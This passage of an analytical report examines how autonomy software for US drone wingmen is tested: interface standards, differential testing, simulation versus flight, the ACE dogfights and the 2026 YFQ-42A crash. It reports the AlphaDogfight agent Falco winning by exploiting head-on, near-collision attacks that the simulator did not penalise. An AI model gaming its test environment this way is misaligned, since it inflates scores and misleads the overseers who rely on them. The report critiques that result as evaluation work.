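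If the aircraft strays outside the area, testers who have recorded the messages crossing both boundaries can compare the corners in the order with the points in the route. If the route leaves the area, the mission autonomy planned it badly. If the route stays inside it but the reported positions drift away from the route, the fault is in the flight autonomy or the navigation sensors. The Department of Defense expects standard interfaces to let testers reuse their tools for recording and analysing such data. It also recommends building in connections that let testers observe the software's internal decisions, because the messages can show that a route was bad but not why the software chose it.

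Two programs can also interpret the same message differently, because many UCI fields are optional. Suppose the pilot's order contains no height range. One program might keep the height from its previous order, while another picks the best height for its sensors. Both comply unless the standard has a rule for the missing field. If an F-22 is already patrolling at the height the second program picks, that choice could cause a collision.

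### The two flights of February 2026

On 12 February 2026, General Atomics announced that Sidekick had flown on the YFQ-42A for more than four hours. The autonomy mode was switched on from a ground station, and the human operator then sent "various commands" directly to the aircraft. The company said the aircraft carried them out "with high accuracy", but it didn't list the commands or define accuracy. Four hours is long enough to find some faults in the connection, such as a message queue that slowly fills up. The flight is weak evidence about tactics, since the aircraft may have spent much of that time following simple instructions.

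On the same day, the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards mission benefits from Air Force move to CCA open architecture* (2026) reported that Collins and Shield AI had both started semi-autonomous flight testing, and drew the broader conclusion that the programme was proving the architecture across different airframes and vendors. But Defense One's *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* reported that Anduril and Shield AI had not yet flown a CCA together, though Anduril expected to do so "very soon". On that account, the public evidence on 12 February was limited to one mission autonomy program on one CCA, so it did not yet show software and aircraft being mixed and matched.

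The second flight, on 24 February, was more informative. Colonel Helfrich revealed it at a conference, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, and both companies then announced it. The YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a designated point, where Hivemind took over and completed a series of test cards. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, which completed the same test points before the aircraft landed, according to Anduril's release in ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026).

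The announcements don't describe the human's part in the flight. Anduril told Janes after the aircraft's first flight in 2025 that all its flight tests would be semi-autonomous, with an operator on the loop, so that was probably the arrangement in February too. It would still be useful to know who commanded the switch and whether the operator ever had to step in.

The handover is worth testing separately. At the switch, the new program needs the current order, the aircraft's position and any restrictions that have changed since take-off. If it receives an outdated no-fly zone, it can take control smoothly and then turn into forbidden airspace. Anduril called the switch seamless, but didn't say in its release how much information passed from Hivemind to Lattice, or whether Lattice started a new set of tasks.

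General Atomics' MQ-20 had already switched in mid-air between Hivemind and the company's own software in 2025. The February flight achieved the same result on a CCA and added a shared set of test points, but nobody has published the two programs' scores on them. Everyone who reported the flight had an interest in its success, because Anduril and Shield AI were selling the products and Helfrich was running the programme.

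### The gains that the Air Force expects

Selling the software separately keeps vendors competing, and a common interface makes it easier for another company to join late. Prus reports in *U.S. Air Force selects Anduril Lattice mission autonomy software* that in February the Air Force wasn't considering Lattice for the first batch of CCAs, but later picked it for the next phase. Competition gives vendors a reason to fix faults, but also to stay quiet about any that testers haven't found.

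Government ownership of the interface helps with that second problem because the Air Force can specify what testers record at the boundary without negotiating for access to a manufacturer's private format. Because the interface is published, a company outside the programme can now build a test tool for it too. Owning the interface doesn't give the government the mission software, its training data or its source code, which it would have to obtain under the software contracts.

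According to the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, companies can move autonomy software between aircraft "in hours rather than months". The clearest public figure behind such claims is for replacing an operator's interface in a laboratory, a much smaller job than putting new mission autonomy on a jet. Taylor (2025) reports in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* that an Air Force colonel, John Dayton, told a conference that replacing a human-machine interface had once taken four months and now took under five hours, and that the approach was "proving itself out in the lab".

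According to Anduril, its engineers and Shield AI's spent several months on that larger job of integration before the YFQ-44A switched programs in the air. They ran simulations, then tests with the real flight hardware. Anduril says the A-GRA made this fast, and it may well have, since the work could have taken years with a private interface. Later swaps should be quicker, because engineers only have to build most of the connection once.

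### Using one program to check another

Interchangeable programs make differential testing possible. Testers give two programs the same inputs and look for cases where they respond differently. An engineer investigates each difference as a possible fault. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down the correct response in advance, which may be impossible for a complicated air battle.

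Tactical problems, though, often have several good solutions. One program may fly its circuit clockwise and the other anticlockwise, and flagging every such difference would waste testers' time. Testers learn more by comparing important results, such as whether each aircraft stayed in its area, how close it came to other aircraft and how much fuel it had left. If one program lands with 20% of its fuel and the other with 3%, the second program's low reserve needs an explanation even if both finished the patrol.

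A simulator can give both programs the same starting situation. Once the programs make different decisions, they face different situations, so testers can compare later decisions only by their results. In flight, even the starting conditions differ. On 24 February Hivemind went first, so Lattice flew the same test points with less fuel and perhaps in a different wind. A fair comparison would need repeated flights, with the order reversed on half of them.

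Differential testing misses an error when both programs make the same mistake. Suppose each program mishandles 100 out of 10,000 scenarios. If the errors are unrelated, the programs will fail together in about one scenario, so comparing them flags about 198 scenarios and misses one. If they share 40 of their failures and respond in the same wrong way each time, the comparison flags only 120 scenarios and misses 40. The tester might conclude from the fewer disagreements that the software is better, even though each program still mishandles 100 scenarios.

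Programs from competing companies can easily share errors. They may receive the same wrong position from the same sensor, or may have trained against the same inaccurate model of an enemy missile. They may also follow the same mistaken definition in the A-GRA, the interface that makes it possible to compare them. Testers therefore need some checks that depend on neither program. They can measure the aircraft's real position with a ground radar, and they can apply a fixed minimum distance between aircraft even when the two programs agree.

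### Conformance and behaviour

A conformance test checks whether a component follows the standard. Typically, testers send it valid and invalid messages and examine the replies. A program that passes can receive an order and answer it properly. Without this test, a failed mission might only mean that two companies used different units for height. But a pass is very little evidence of what the program will do with an order.

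Two programs can accept the same order to patrol until 14:30 and still respond differently when an unknown aircraft appears at the edge of the area. One leaves its circuit to identify the aircraft, while the other keeps to its circuit and reports it. Every message from both programs is valid. A commander might want either response, depending on the mission, but would want to know beforehand which one to expect, and only tests of behaviour in that situation can show this.

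The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* makes the stronger claim that separating mission systems from safety-critical ones allows rapid updates "without impacting airworthiness". Airworthiness means that the aircraft itself is safe to fly. If the flight autonomy rejects every command that would stall or overstress the jet, a bad update to the mission software is unlikely to cause either problem. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of isolation, with changes to critical code tested thoroughly and other changes tested more lightly.

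However, a route can be easy to fly and still dangerous. It might cross another aircraft's path or leave too little fuel to get home. The flight autonomy would accept such a route unless it also checked traffic and fuel. Mission software can therefore cause an accident even if the aircraft remains airworthy, so a tester can't treat all of it as non-critical just because an interface separates it from the flight autonomy.

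Components that work well separately can also fail together. Suppose an update makes the mission autonomy send a corrected heading ten times a second instead of once. The messages are all valid, and on one aircraft the flight autonomy smooths the corrections and the jet flies steadily. On the other, it reacts to each correction and the jet begins to weave. The Department of Defense warns that modular designs can hide growing dependencies between components, which makes failures of this kind hard to trace. The YFQ-44A therefore still needs its own integration tests, although a good result on the YFQ-42A is useful evidence about it.

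The number of such tests grows quickly. Two aircraft types and the six companies in the software pool that the Air Force announced in June 2026 make 12 pairings. If each company releases four versions a year, there are 48 combinations to test annually. The flight autonomy also changes, and two separate updates a year to each aircraft's flight software would raise the count to 72, because every pairing would then change six times. If CCAs with different software fly together, testers also have to consider 78 possible two-aircraft formations, even with only one current version of each program.

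This overstates the near-term burden, because the Air Force doesn't plan to field all six products. At the same rate of release, the three companies now developing software would mean 24 combinations, and a single provider would mean eight.

Defenders of open standards can also reasonably argue that a shared standard reduces the work of testing each combination. Once testers have written a library of scenarios for the A-GRA, they can run it on every compliant program and use the same tools to record and score the results. With private interfaces, they might have to build and check a different set of tools for each combination. *Assured Armaments Reference Architecture (AARA)* (2025), which concerns a similar standard for weapons, argues that well-defined interfaces reduce the scope of regression testing. A 2018 U.S. Air Force briefing said that testers benefit from working with a familiar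 architecture.

Reuse saves much more in simulation than in flight. Suppose a full set of integration flights takes 20 hours. Flying it for all 48 combinations would take 960 hours a year. Flying the full set once a year for each pairing, and only five hours for each of the other three releases, would cut the total to 420 hours. That saving is safe only if engineers can show that the three smaller releases did not change the untested behaviour, which is difficult when a release includes a retrained neural network.

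Choosing one provider would save more, since one program on two aircraft would need only 70 flight hours a year under the same plan. But testers would then have no second current program to compare it with. The Air Force could license a rival product from the pool and run it in simulation only as a check, but it would have to pay for the licence and keep the product up to date.

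## Evidence from simulation

Most of the evidence about learned air-combat software comes from simulation, because this software needs far more practice than any air force could fly. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a simulated dogfighting contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. The winning program, Falco, had trained on at least four billion examples over about five weeks, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA*. That much practice in real aircraft would also have destroyed many of them. Falco's developer said that in earlier rounds its agents dropped below the minimum altitude almost half the time when they were on the defensive.

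Simulation is also fast. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) describes an open-source simulator for combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use radar and missiles against opponents they can't see. On a desktop computer, it runs a one-against-one fight about 104 times faster than real time. At that speed, a thousand five-minute fights take 48 minutes, whereas real aircraft would need 83 hours for the fighting alone.

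### From a flight model to a live aircraft

Simulations differ in how much of the real system they include.

| Set-up | Real parts | What testers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified flight model | None | Which tactics and training methods look promising |
| Detailed flight model | None | How the tactics trade height, speed and turning |
| Software in the loop | The software that will fly | Whether the code itself has faults |
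| Hardware in the loop | Also the flight computer | Whether it responds in time |
| Live aircraft, simulated opponent | Also the airframe, engine and air | Whether the software can control the real aircraft |

Selmonaj and colleagues built a relatively simple simulator. Every tenth of a second, it moves each aircraft according to its speed and direction, ignoring the forces on it. A detailed model calculates those forces and how they turn and accelerate the aircraft.

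More realistic tests are usually slower. A real flight computer runs at its normal speed, so a thousand five-minute fights would take three and a half days on one computer. The Department of Defense warns that some autonomy software also runs properly only in real time, which removes much of the advantage of simulating it.

The last row of the table is a form of live, virtual and constructive testing. Live means real people operating real systems, virtual means real people operating simulated ones, and constructive means that the people are simulated too. In a test that combines all three, an F-16 in the air might fight an enemy jet that a pilot is flying in a ground simulator, while a computer generates the missile batteries below. The F-16 can't collide with a simulated opponent, and the opponent can be a type that the Air Force has no access to. The YFQ-44A's first missile shot, at a digital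 target, used the same idea. So did the first flights of learned dogfighting software on the X-62A in December 2022, which used simulated adversaries and weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

A simulated opponent usually reaches the software as a clean stream of positions, so the test reveals little about the sensors. But bypassing the sensors can help testers locate a fault. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers flew an uncrewed interceptor with a learned controller. The aircraft had trouble keeping a real moving target in its field of view, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the controller or the perception had caused a failed attempt. They switched to virtual targets, which the aircraft could intercept. This was good evidence that the controller worked outside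 the simulator, but the perception problem remained.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, had less than a year to build an agent that could fly a simulated F-16. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation environment around JSBSim, an open-source flight model. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the laboratory ran the contest. The first two events, in November 2019 and January 2020, matched the teams' agents against the laboratory's own. In the final, on 18–20 August 2020, the teams' agents also fought each other, and Falco, from the small company Heron Systems, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4.

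Falco then fought an F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Banger sat in a replica cockpit and wore a virtual-reality headset. They fought five times from neutral starting positions, and Falco won all five.

The contest had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent by keeping it inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the rule for the damage per second at a distance of d feet:

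D = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage therefore rose from zero at 3,000 feet to 0.5 per second at 1,750 feet and 1 per second at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if it took too much damage or flew below 1,000 feet. Pope and colleagues do not mention collisions in their description of the rules.

The simulator also gave the agents the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. With such a narrow cone, an error of one degree in the target's direction is enough to move the target from the centre to the edge. The headset was meant to give Banger matching information, but he had to read it from a display while flying. He did not, however, have to endure the heavy g-forces of a real dogfight.

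Falco won mainly by firing from the front as the two aircraft first closed on each other. American training rules forbid such attacks. Pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not fire from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, where 180 degrees is head-on. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely violated these limits. The rules mainly prevent collisions, but they also matter in combat, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

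The training rules don't apply in war, so Falco's tactic shouldn't count as cheating. Banger said he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot at an enemy. A Navy squadron commander, writing for the defence news site The War Zone, put the accurate gun attacks from the front first in his list of what had impressed him. But Banger had practised throughout his career under rules that discouraged this kind of attack, and Falco had trained in a simulator where a near miss did no harm. The score therefore probably overstates how well the tactic would work with real aircraft.

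Five fights are also a small sample, since a program that wins only 55% of its fights will win five in a row about one time in twenty. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. Banger changed tactics in the last fight and survived longer, while the rules prevented Falco from learning during the event, so we don't know how he would have done over fifty fights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) quotes Javorsek's fair description of the result, that the software had consistently beaten a human pilot "in this limited environment".

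### Later simulation studies

Gregory Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, argues in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the assessment of this software is too slow. In Air Combat Evolution, the programme that followed AlphaDogfight, training could take years, and teams had to accept a fixed task, fixed observations and controls, and a fixed training method. Search worries that this leaves them little time to discover which combination works.

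Tunnel is a training environment of fewer than 300 lines of code in which a simulated F-16 has to fly along a corridor about 1.5 nautical miles long and four wingspans wide without touching the walls. Users can change the sensors or the task within days. In a week-long study, reinforcement learning reached the end only some of the time with nine distance readings and failed with a much denser array of readings. A network that imitated an autopilot succeeded, but one that imitated a simple hand-built controller failed, even though that controller flew the corridor reliably.

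These results only weakly support Search's advice to use the simplest method that works, because he grades each method as success, marginal or failure and gives no success rates. His complaint about fixed set-ups is a good one when a team is choosing between methods. But Tunnel can't shorten the later stages, because somebody still has to check the chosen method on the real computer and aircraft.

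Selmonaj and colleagues tested a "commander" policy that chooses when each aircraft should fight or escape. Their best version won 63.7% of 1,000 three-against-three fights, lost 16.2% and drew the rest. The opponents also had trained policies for fighting and escaping but switched between them at random, so this was a fair test of whether the commander's choices helped. Chance could shift the win rate by only about three percentage points either way. Letting the commander observe each aircraft's three nearest opponents instead of two had a much larger effect, lowering the win rate to 48.2%.

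A win rate can also leave out outcomes that matter to a commander. In the group's two-against-two tests, an extra penalty for friendly fire reduced the number of aircraft shot down by their own side but led to more draws. The group kept the version without the extra penalty because it performed better, though an air force might well accept more draws in exchange for fewer friendly-fire losses.

*Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) describes work in Brazil that trained simulated F-16s for two-against-two combat beyond visual range. The aircraft started head-on, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. Hand-written rules handled collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base. The learned policy controlled only the engagement, choosing a heading and speed about every five seconds. The reward depended on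 the whole team's position because aircraft given individual rewards in earlier versions had pursued conflicting goals.

Brazilian fighter pilots watched recordings of the best policy and recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training. This is useful but subjective evidence that the behaviour was sensible. The study reports rewards and the length of fights, but not how often the learned team won, and the reward counted angles and speed but not kills. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that all the aircraft stayed at one altitude, that the opponents never adapted, and that they have not yet tested the software on flight hardware or compared it with real flight data.

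They also trained networks to imitate 30 simulator flights by one pilot, then added synthetic flights to the training data. The synthetic flights made every result worse for the networks that already received full information about the aircraft's motion. The simplest network accounted for 73% of the variation in the pilot's commands without synthetic flights, but only 40% with 150 of them.

These figures cannot be ranked against one another because each study used its own simulator and opponents. Dantas and colleagues say they could not compare their agents directly with earlier ones because most of the other simulators are closed.

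### Where the simulator and the aircraft differ

Sensor noise is the most obvious difference between simulation and flight. A radar estimates a target's position, sometimes loses the target and may report one that doesn't exist. Even tiny errors can matter to a learned policy. Pope and colleagues found that the same network with the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on two kinds of graphics processor. At 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes built up enough to turn a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimal places, which works for rounding errors but not for the much larger errors of a real sensor.

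The delay between readings can also differ between simulation and flight. The interceptor's policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, but in early flight tests it received only 10 to 20. A fighter rolling at 200 degrees a second turns through 20 degrees between readings at ten updates a second, compared with four degrees at 50.

Simulated flights also have to end somewhere, and training does not cover what happens after that point. The interceptor's training flights ended when it reached the target. In real flight it continued past the virtual target, and in three of the six flights against a stationary one it then manoeuvred aggressively to find the target again. The simulation did correctly predict other behaviour, including heavy rudder oscillation.

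The aerodynamics are least certain at the edge of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, heights and manoeuvres an aircraft can safely fly. In gentle flight, air flows smoothly over the wing and the forces are easy to predict. When the wing meets the air at a steep angle, as happens in dogfights, the flow breaks away from the wing and becomes unsteady, and small differences in speed or shape can change the forces a lot.

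Training makes such errors worse because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. A policy might learn, for example, to turn at a speed where the simulator underestimates drag. If 1,000 manoeuvres would each win half of real fights, and the simulator typically misjudges each one's win rate by about five percentage points up or down, the best-looking manoeuvre will appear to win about 66% of the time. Training will favour that manoeuvre. Simulating more fights doesn't help, because the error comes from the simulator rather than from too small a sample.

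Sun and Tan's results show how much a policy's success can depend on the controller that carries out its commands. They trained a policy to fight in a simulated F-16 and then used it, without retraining, in four other aircraft types. The policy chose a heading, height and speed, and a conventional controller moved the control surfaces. With a controller tuned for each type, the policy won 45.5% of its fights on average. With the F-16's controller settings in every aircraft, it won 13.2%. In the F-22, its wins fell from 80% to zero in 960 fights. Only averages remain from this experiment, which was entirely simulated, but it is another reason to test the CCA's mission autonomy on both aircraft types.

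### Domain randomisation

The usual remedy for these differences is domain randomisation. Engineers vary the simulator at random between training flights, for instance by changing the aircraft's weight, engine thrust, sensor noise and delay. If ξ stands for one set of these values and J(π, ξ) is the expected reward of policy π in that version of the simulator, training looks for the policy with the highest average:

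maximise over π: E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn at random

A policy then cannot rely on one exact value of the drag or delay. If the real aircraft falls within the range of simulated ones, the policy has a reasonable chance of coping with it. Pope and colleagues did not use the technique for AlphaDogfight, but named it as one of the next steps towards real aircraft.

Engineers still have to choose the ranges. A policy trained with delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds may fail at 120. Very wide ranges can also hurt performance, because a policy that has to fly both sluggish and responsive aircraft may fly both cautiously. The average win rate can also hide a weakness. If a policy wins 90% of its fights in 95% of the simulated versions and 10% in the others, its average is 86%, but the real aircraft may resemble one of the versions in which it usually loses.

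Randomising a simulator's parameters can't supply an effect that the simulator leaves out. In a very simple flight model, lift keeps rising as the nose points further above the oncoming air, whereas a real wing stalls beyond a certain angle and loses lift. Randomising the strength of the lift by 20% changes how steeply it rises, but pulling harder still gives more lift in every version, so the policy may learn to pull hard enough to stall a real aircraft. Engineers can add the stall to the model, but only if they know it is missing.

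Sun and Tan also trained a policy on all five aircraft types, a crude form of the same technique. With the right controller settings for each aircraft, it won 55% of its fights on average, against 47% for the policy trained on the F-16 alone. With the F-16's settings in every aircraft, it still won fewer than 1% of its fights in the F-22 and the F/A-18. The training had varied the aircraft but apparently always used the right settings for each one.

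### Validating a simulator for a stated use

Validation means checking whether a simulator is accurate enough for a particular purpose. A model that predicts fuel use to within 3% may be fine for planning patrols but useless for judging a gun attack, so calling a simulator "validated" means little unless the purpose is stated. In the Pentagon's system, an official then accredits the simulator, meaning they accept it for that use.

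The basic way to validate a simulator is to compare its results with physical tests, as the Department of Defense recommends. Engineers first decide what the simulator has to predict and how large an error they can accept. They then fly the aircraft through a series of manoeuvres, feed the recorded control movements into the simulator and compare its response with the aircraft's. Some of the flights used for this comparison should be kept out of the data used to tune the simulator, just as a test set is kept out of a neural network's training data.

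Whether a simulator passes can depend on which flights are used to check it. Suppose engineers compare 200 manoeuvres in the simulator with the same manoeuvres in real flight, and set a limit of 5% on the average error in turning rate. The simulator is wrong by 2% in 190 ordinary manoeuvres and by 25% in ten violent ones. The average error is just over 3%, so the simulator passes. But a dogfighting policy may spend half its time in violent manoeuvres, and the simulator's average error across all its flying would then be 13.5%. The engineers need to report the error separately for each region of flight and weight it by the time the policy spends there.

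Testers have the least flight data for checking a simulator in the conditions where they most need one. They simulate stalls near the ground, near-collisions and multiple failures because those tests are too dangerous to fly, so they have few or no flights to compare with the results. A simulator that closely matches ordinary flight may still be wrong in these rare cases, where different physics may dominate. The Department of Defense guidebook is therefore too optimistic when it says that simulation offers a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases". Its warning against over-reliance on simulation is better supported, as is its statement that simulation should not replace live testing.

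Simulated failures are still useful because engineers can often trace their cause. If the software flies into the ground in a simulator, they can study the recording and often establish whether the fault is in the software or the model. A successful run in the same conditions is weaker evidence, because an error in the model may have made the task easier. Engineers can also extend the range in which they trust the model by flying slightly harder manoeuvres in each test flight and correcting the model before they go further. This works for the aircraft's own aerodynamics, but not for an enemy missile that nobody on their side has ever flown against, because the simulated missile is based on an intelligence estimate that the test flights can't correct.

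## Evidence from test flights and exercises

In a test flight the air, the engine and the sensors are real, so the results don't depend on how well a simulator models them. But flights are few and expensive, testers plan them around safety, and the organisations that run them choose what to publish. The most revealing publicly reported flights of combat software trained by machine learning took place in 2022 and 2023, in a converted F-16 with pilots aboard.

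### The X-62A flights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) put machine-learning agents into the X-62A, the Air Force's two-seat F-16 test bed. The agents first controlled its flight path in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*. The team made 21 test flights over that period. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights, but the Pentagon's dates include September, so the 21 more likely include the dogfights.

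The agents learned from billions of simulated fights. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, said that they consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but also that the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. That omission matters a great deal in a dogfight. The radius of a level turn is

r = v² / (g √(n² − 1))

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and n is the load factor, the number of times its own weight that the aircraft's wings have to carry. Engineers designed the F-16 for a load factor of about 9, which at 250 metres per second gives a radius of about 710 metres. A simulated jet that can reach 12 without breaking turns in about 530 metres and will usually get behind its opponent. The team added the structural limits before the live flights, and the earlier wins say little about a fight between real aircraft.

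The team made the X-62A's test flights harder in steps, moving from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones and then to nose-to-nose engagements, according to the Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Starting with defence was probably safer, because the human pilot of the aircraft behind could see the X-62A and break off. Some fights began head-on and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage, and this variety gives better evidence than repeating a single set-up.

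At their closest, the two jets were 2,000 feet apart at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their closing speed, since fighters normally do their hardest turning below the speed of sound. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the speed as Mach 2.) If so, they were about 1.1 seconds from meeting, and a safety pilot who took half a second to react would have used nearly half of that time. The distance was four times the 500-foot minimum in American training rules, so these fights did not repeat the near-collisions of AlphaDogfight.

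The safety pilots could disengage the agent without relying on its software. Kohler said they never had to during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the flights leading up to them. This is good evidence that the agents flew acceptably in the situations the team chose. A count of the engagements that either crew ended early would strengthen it, because a pilot can call off a fight without using the safety switch.

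The software also kept changing. The team altered more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, an average of nearly 5,000 for each flight. It sometimes produced a new version within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, and engineers could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft or after take-off. During the earlier flights, the crew switched between agents in the air to compare them. This is a good way to develop software, but it means that the 21 flights tested different versions, and the agents that fought in September may have flown only a few times before.

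### How the team judged the agents

In AlphaDogfight, Falco routinely broke the training rules that keep pilots from colliding. ACE aimed to produce agents that obeyed them. The Pentagon divided the requirements into safety (staying inside the flight envelope and avoiding the ground and other aircraft) and ethics (combat training rules, the zones where a weapon may be used and a clear line of fire). The Pentagon said the team had developed new ways to train agents to comply and to test whether they did, because methods for formally proving compliance weren't yet available.

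Testers can check many of these rules from the flight recordings. If both jets record their positions 20 times a second, a three-minute fight produces 3,600 data points, and a short program can flag each one where the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart or the agent fired from a forbidden angle. As well as counting violations, testers need to know how long each one lasted and how far the aircraft went past the limit, because passing at 490 feet for a tenth of a second is much less serious than passing at 50 feet.

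According to DARPA's video, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. None of these accounts gives the measurements behind that statement or makes clear whether it covers the rules on firing as well as flying. The people who judged compliance were also on the team that built and flew the agents. The statement is credible, because a serious violation would have endangered the pilots aboard both jets, but outsiders can't check it.

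Officials did not release the win–loss record either, citing national security. Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested, and he has a point, because ACE was mainly about whether pilots could trust learned software to fly a fighter. But without the record, the public evidence from ACE is about safety and shows almost nothing about how well the agents fought. The closest thing to a result is a remark by Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force. He said in December 2023 that DARPA had briefed him on crewed and uncrewed fighters and that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not make clear whether he meant real or simulated fights.

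Kendall attributed the advantage to speed, saying that the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act while software takes a microsecond, which is an exaggeration. Lockheed's AlphaDogfight agent made 50 decisions a second, or one every 20 milliseconds, and an aircraft then needs time to roll and turn. But 20 milliseconds is still only about a tenth of a fast human reaction time, so the software does have an advantage in a close fight.

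Kendall has also said that ACE's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with the CCA. The experiment only partly supports that decision. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said at the time that there was no way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The X-62A could still fly because, unlike a CCA, it had pilots aboard who could take over.

### Later flights in crewed fighters

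There is only one X-62A and many users are waiting for it, so the Air Force began adapting more F-16s for autonomy tests under a programme called VENOM. It planned to modify six at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. As in the X-62A, a pilot in the cockpit would start and stop the software. Testing whether two learned agents cooperate also requires more than one such jet.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), addresses the harder problem of combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. Agents in AlphaDogfight received their opponent's exact position, but at long range the radars on two aircraft may give slightly different positions for the same target, and the agents have to agree on which of them will shoot. AIR also aims to improve the simulators by building fast models that estimate their own uncertainty and get better with flight data.

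The first public flights of a learned agent in a long-range fight came from Sweden. Saab and the German defence company Helsing announced in June 2025 that Helsing's agent, Centaur, had controlled a Gripen E fighter on three flights between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the onboard pilot when to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, and the companies varied the starting distances and speeds and at times cut off command and control data. The Gripen E is a production fighter with its own sensors, so it allowed a more realistic test of sensor use than the X-62A could. However, three flights are very few, and the companies reporting the success were selling the aircraft and the agent.

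### The April 2026 crash

The most informative CCA flight of 2026 may be the YFQ-42A flight that crashed on 6 April. The aircraft crashed at about 1 p.m. after taking off from an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. The company stopped flight tests the same day, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

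An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how much to move the controls. Lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft 10% heavier than its autopilot is set for needs about 5% more speed to leave the ground at the same angle. If the centre of gravity is further back than the autopilot is set for, the nose responds more strongly to each command, and corrections can overshoot. There may be time to recover at 30,000 feet, but there is almost none just after take-off.

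"Miscalculation" could mean that someone loaded a wrong number, that the software estimated the values badly in flight or that a formula was wrong. Each would need a different check. A wrong number is especially hard to find in simulation, because engineers may copy the same figures into the simulator and the autopilot, leaving no mismatch to detect. Putting the fuelled aircraft on scales is an independent check and costs very little. General Atomics also didn't say how many earlier flights had used the faulty version, so readers can't tell how long the error went unnoticed.

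The YFQ-42A's autopilot was separate from the mission autonomy software that chooses tactics, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reported, so the crash is not evidence against that software.

The company and the Air Force investigated the mishap jointly, and unnamed technical authorities approved the corrected software. Flights resumed on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). Four weeks later, the Air Force ordered the aircraft into production. The investigators knew the aircraft well, which probably helped them find the fault quickly, but both organisations also had an interest in resuming flights.

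Colonel Helfrich said that the response validated the programme's choice to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*. Losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert is clearly better than losing a production aircraft beside a crewed fighter, and the crash revealed a fault that engineers could fix. But he also said that the team had "pushed the envelope", and a wrong weight or balance calculation shortly after take-off doesn't sound like a result of testing the aircraft's limits. The approach would look better if the programme could show that cheaper ground tests could not have found the error.

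### Two missile launches at digital targets

On 10 July a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, over the Mojave Desert. The date comes from a U.S. Air Force photo caption, *Test phase* (2026). The firing followed months of preparation. The jet first carried inert missiles to show that it handled properly with them, and testers then checked in a simulated environment that the aircraft and weapon carried out an operator's commands.

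The target was digital, so no missile could hit it. An Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026), but The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) interpreted its coloured bands as the markings of a live warhead and motor. The motor must have been live for the missile to fly. Whether it carried a warhead makes little difference to the evidence, since there was nothing to destroy.

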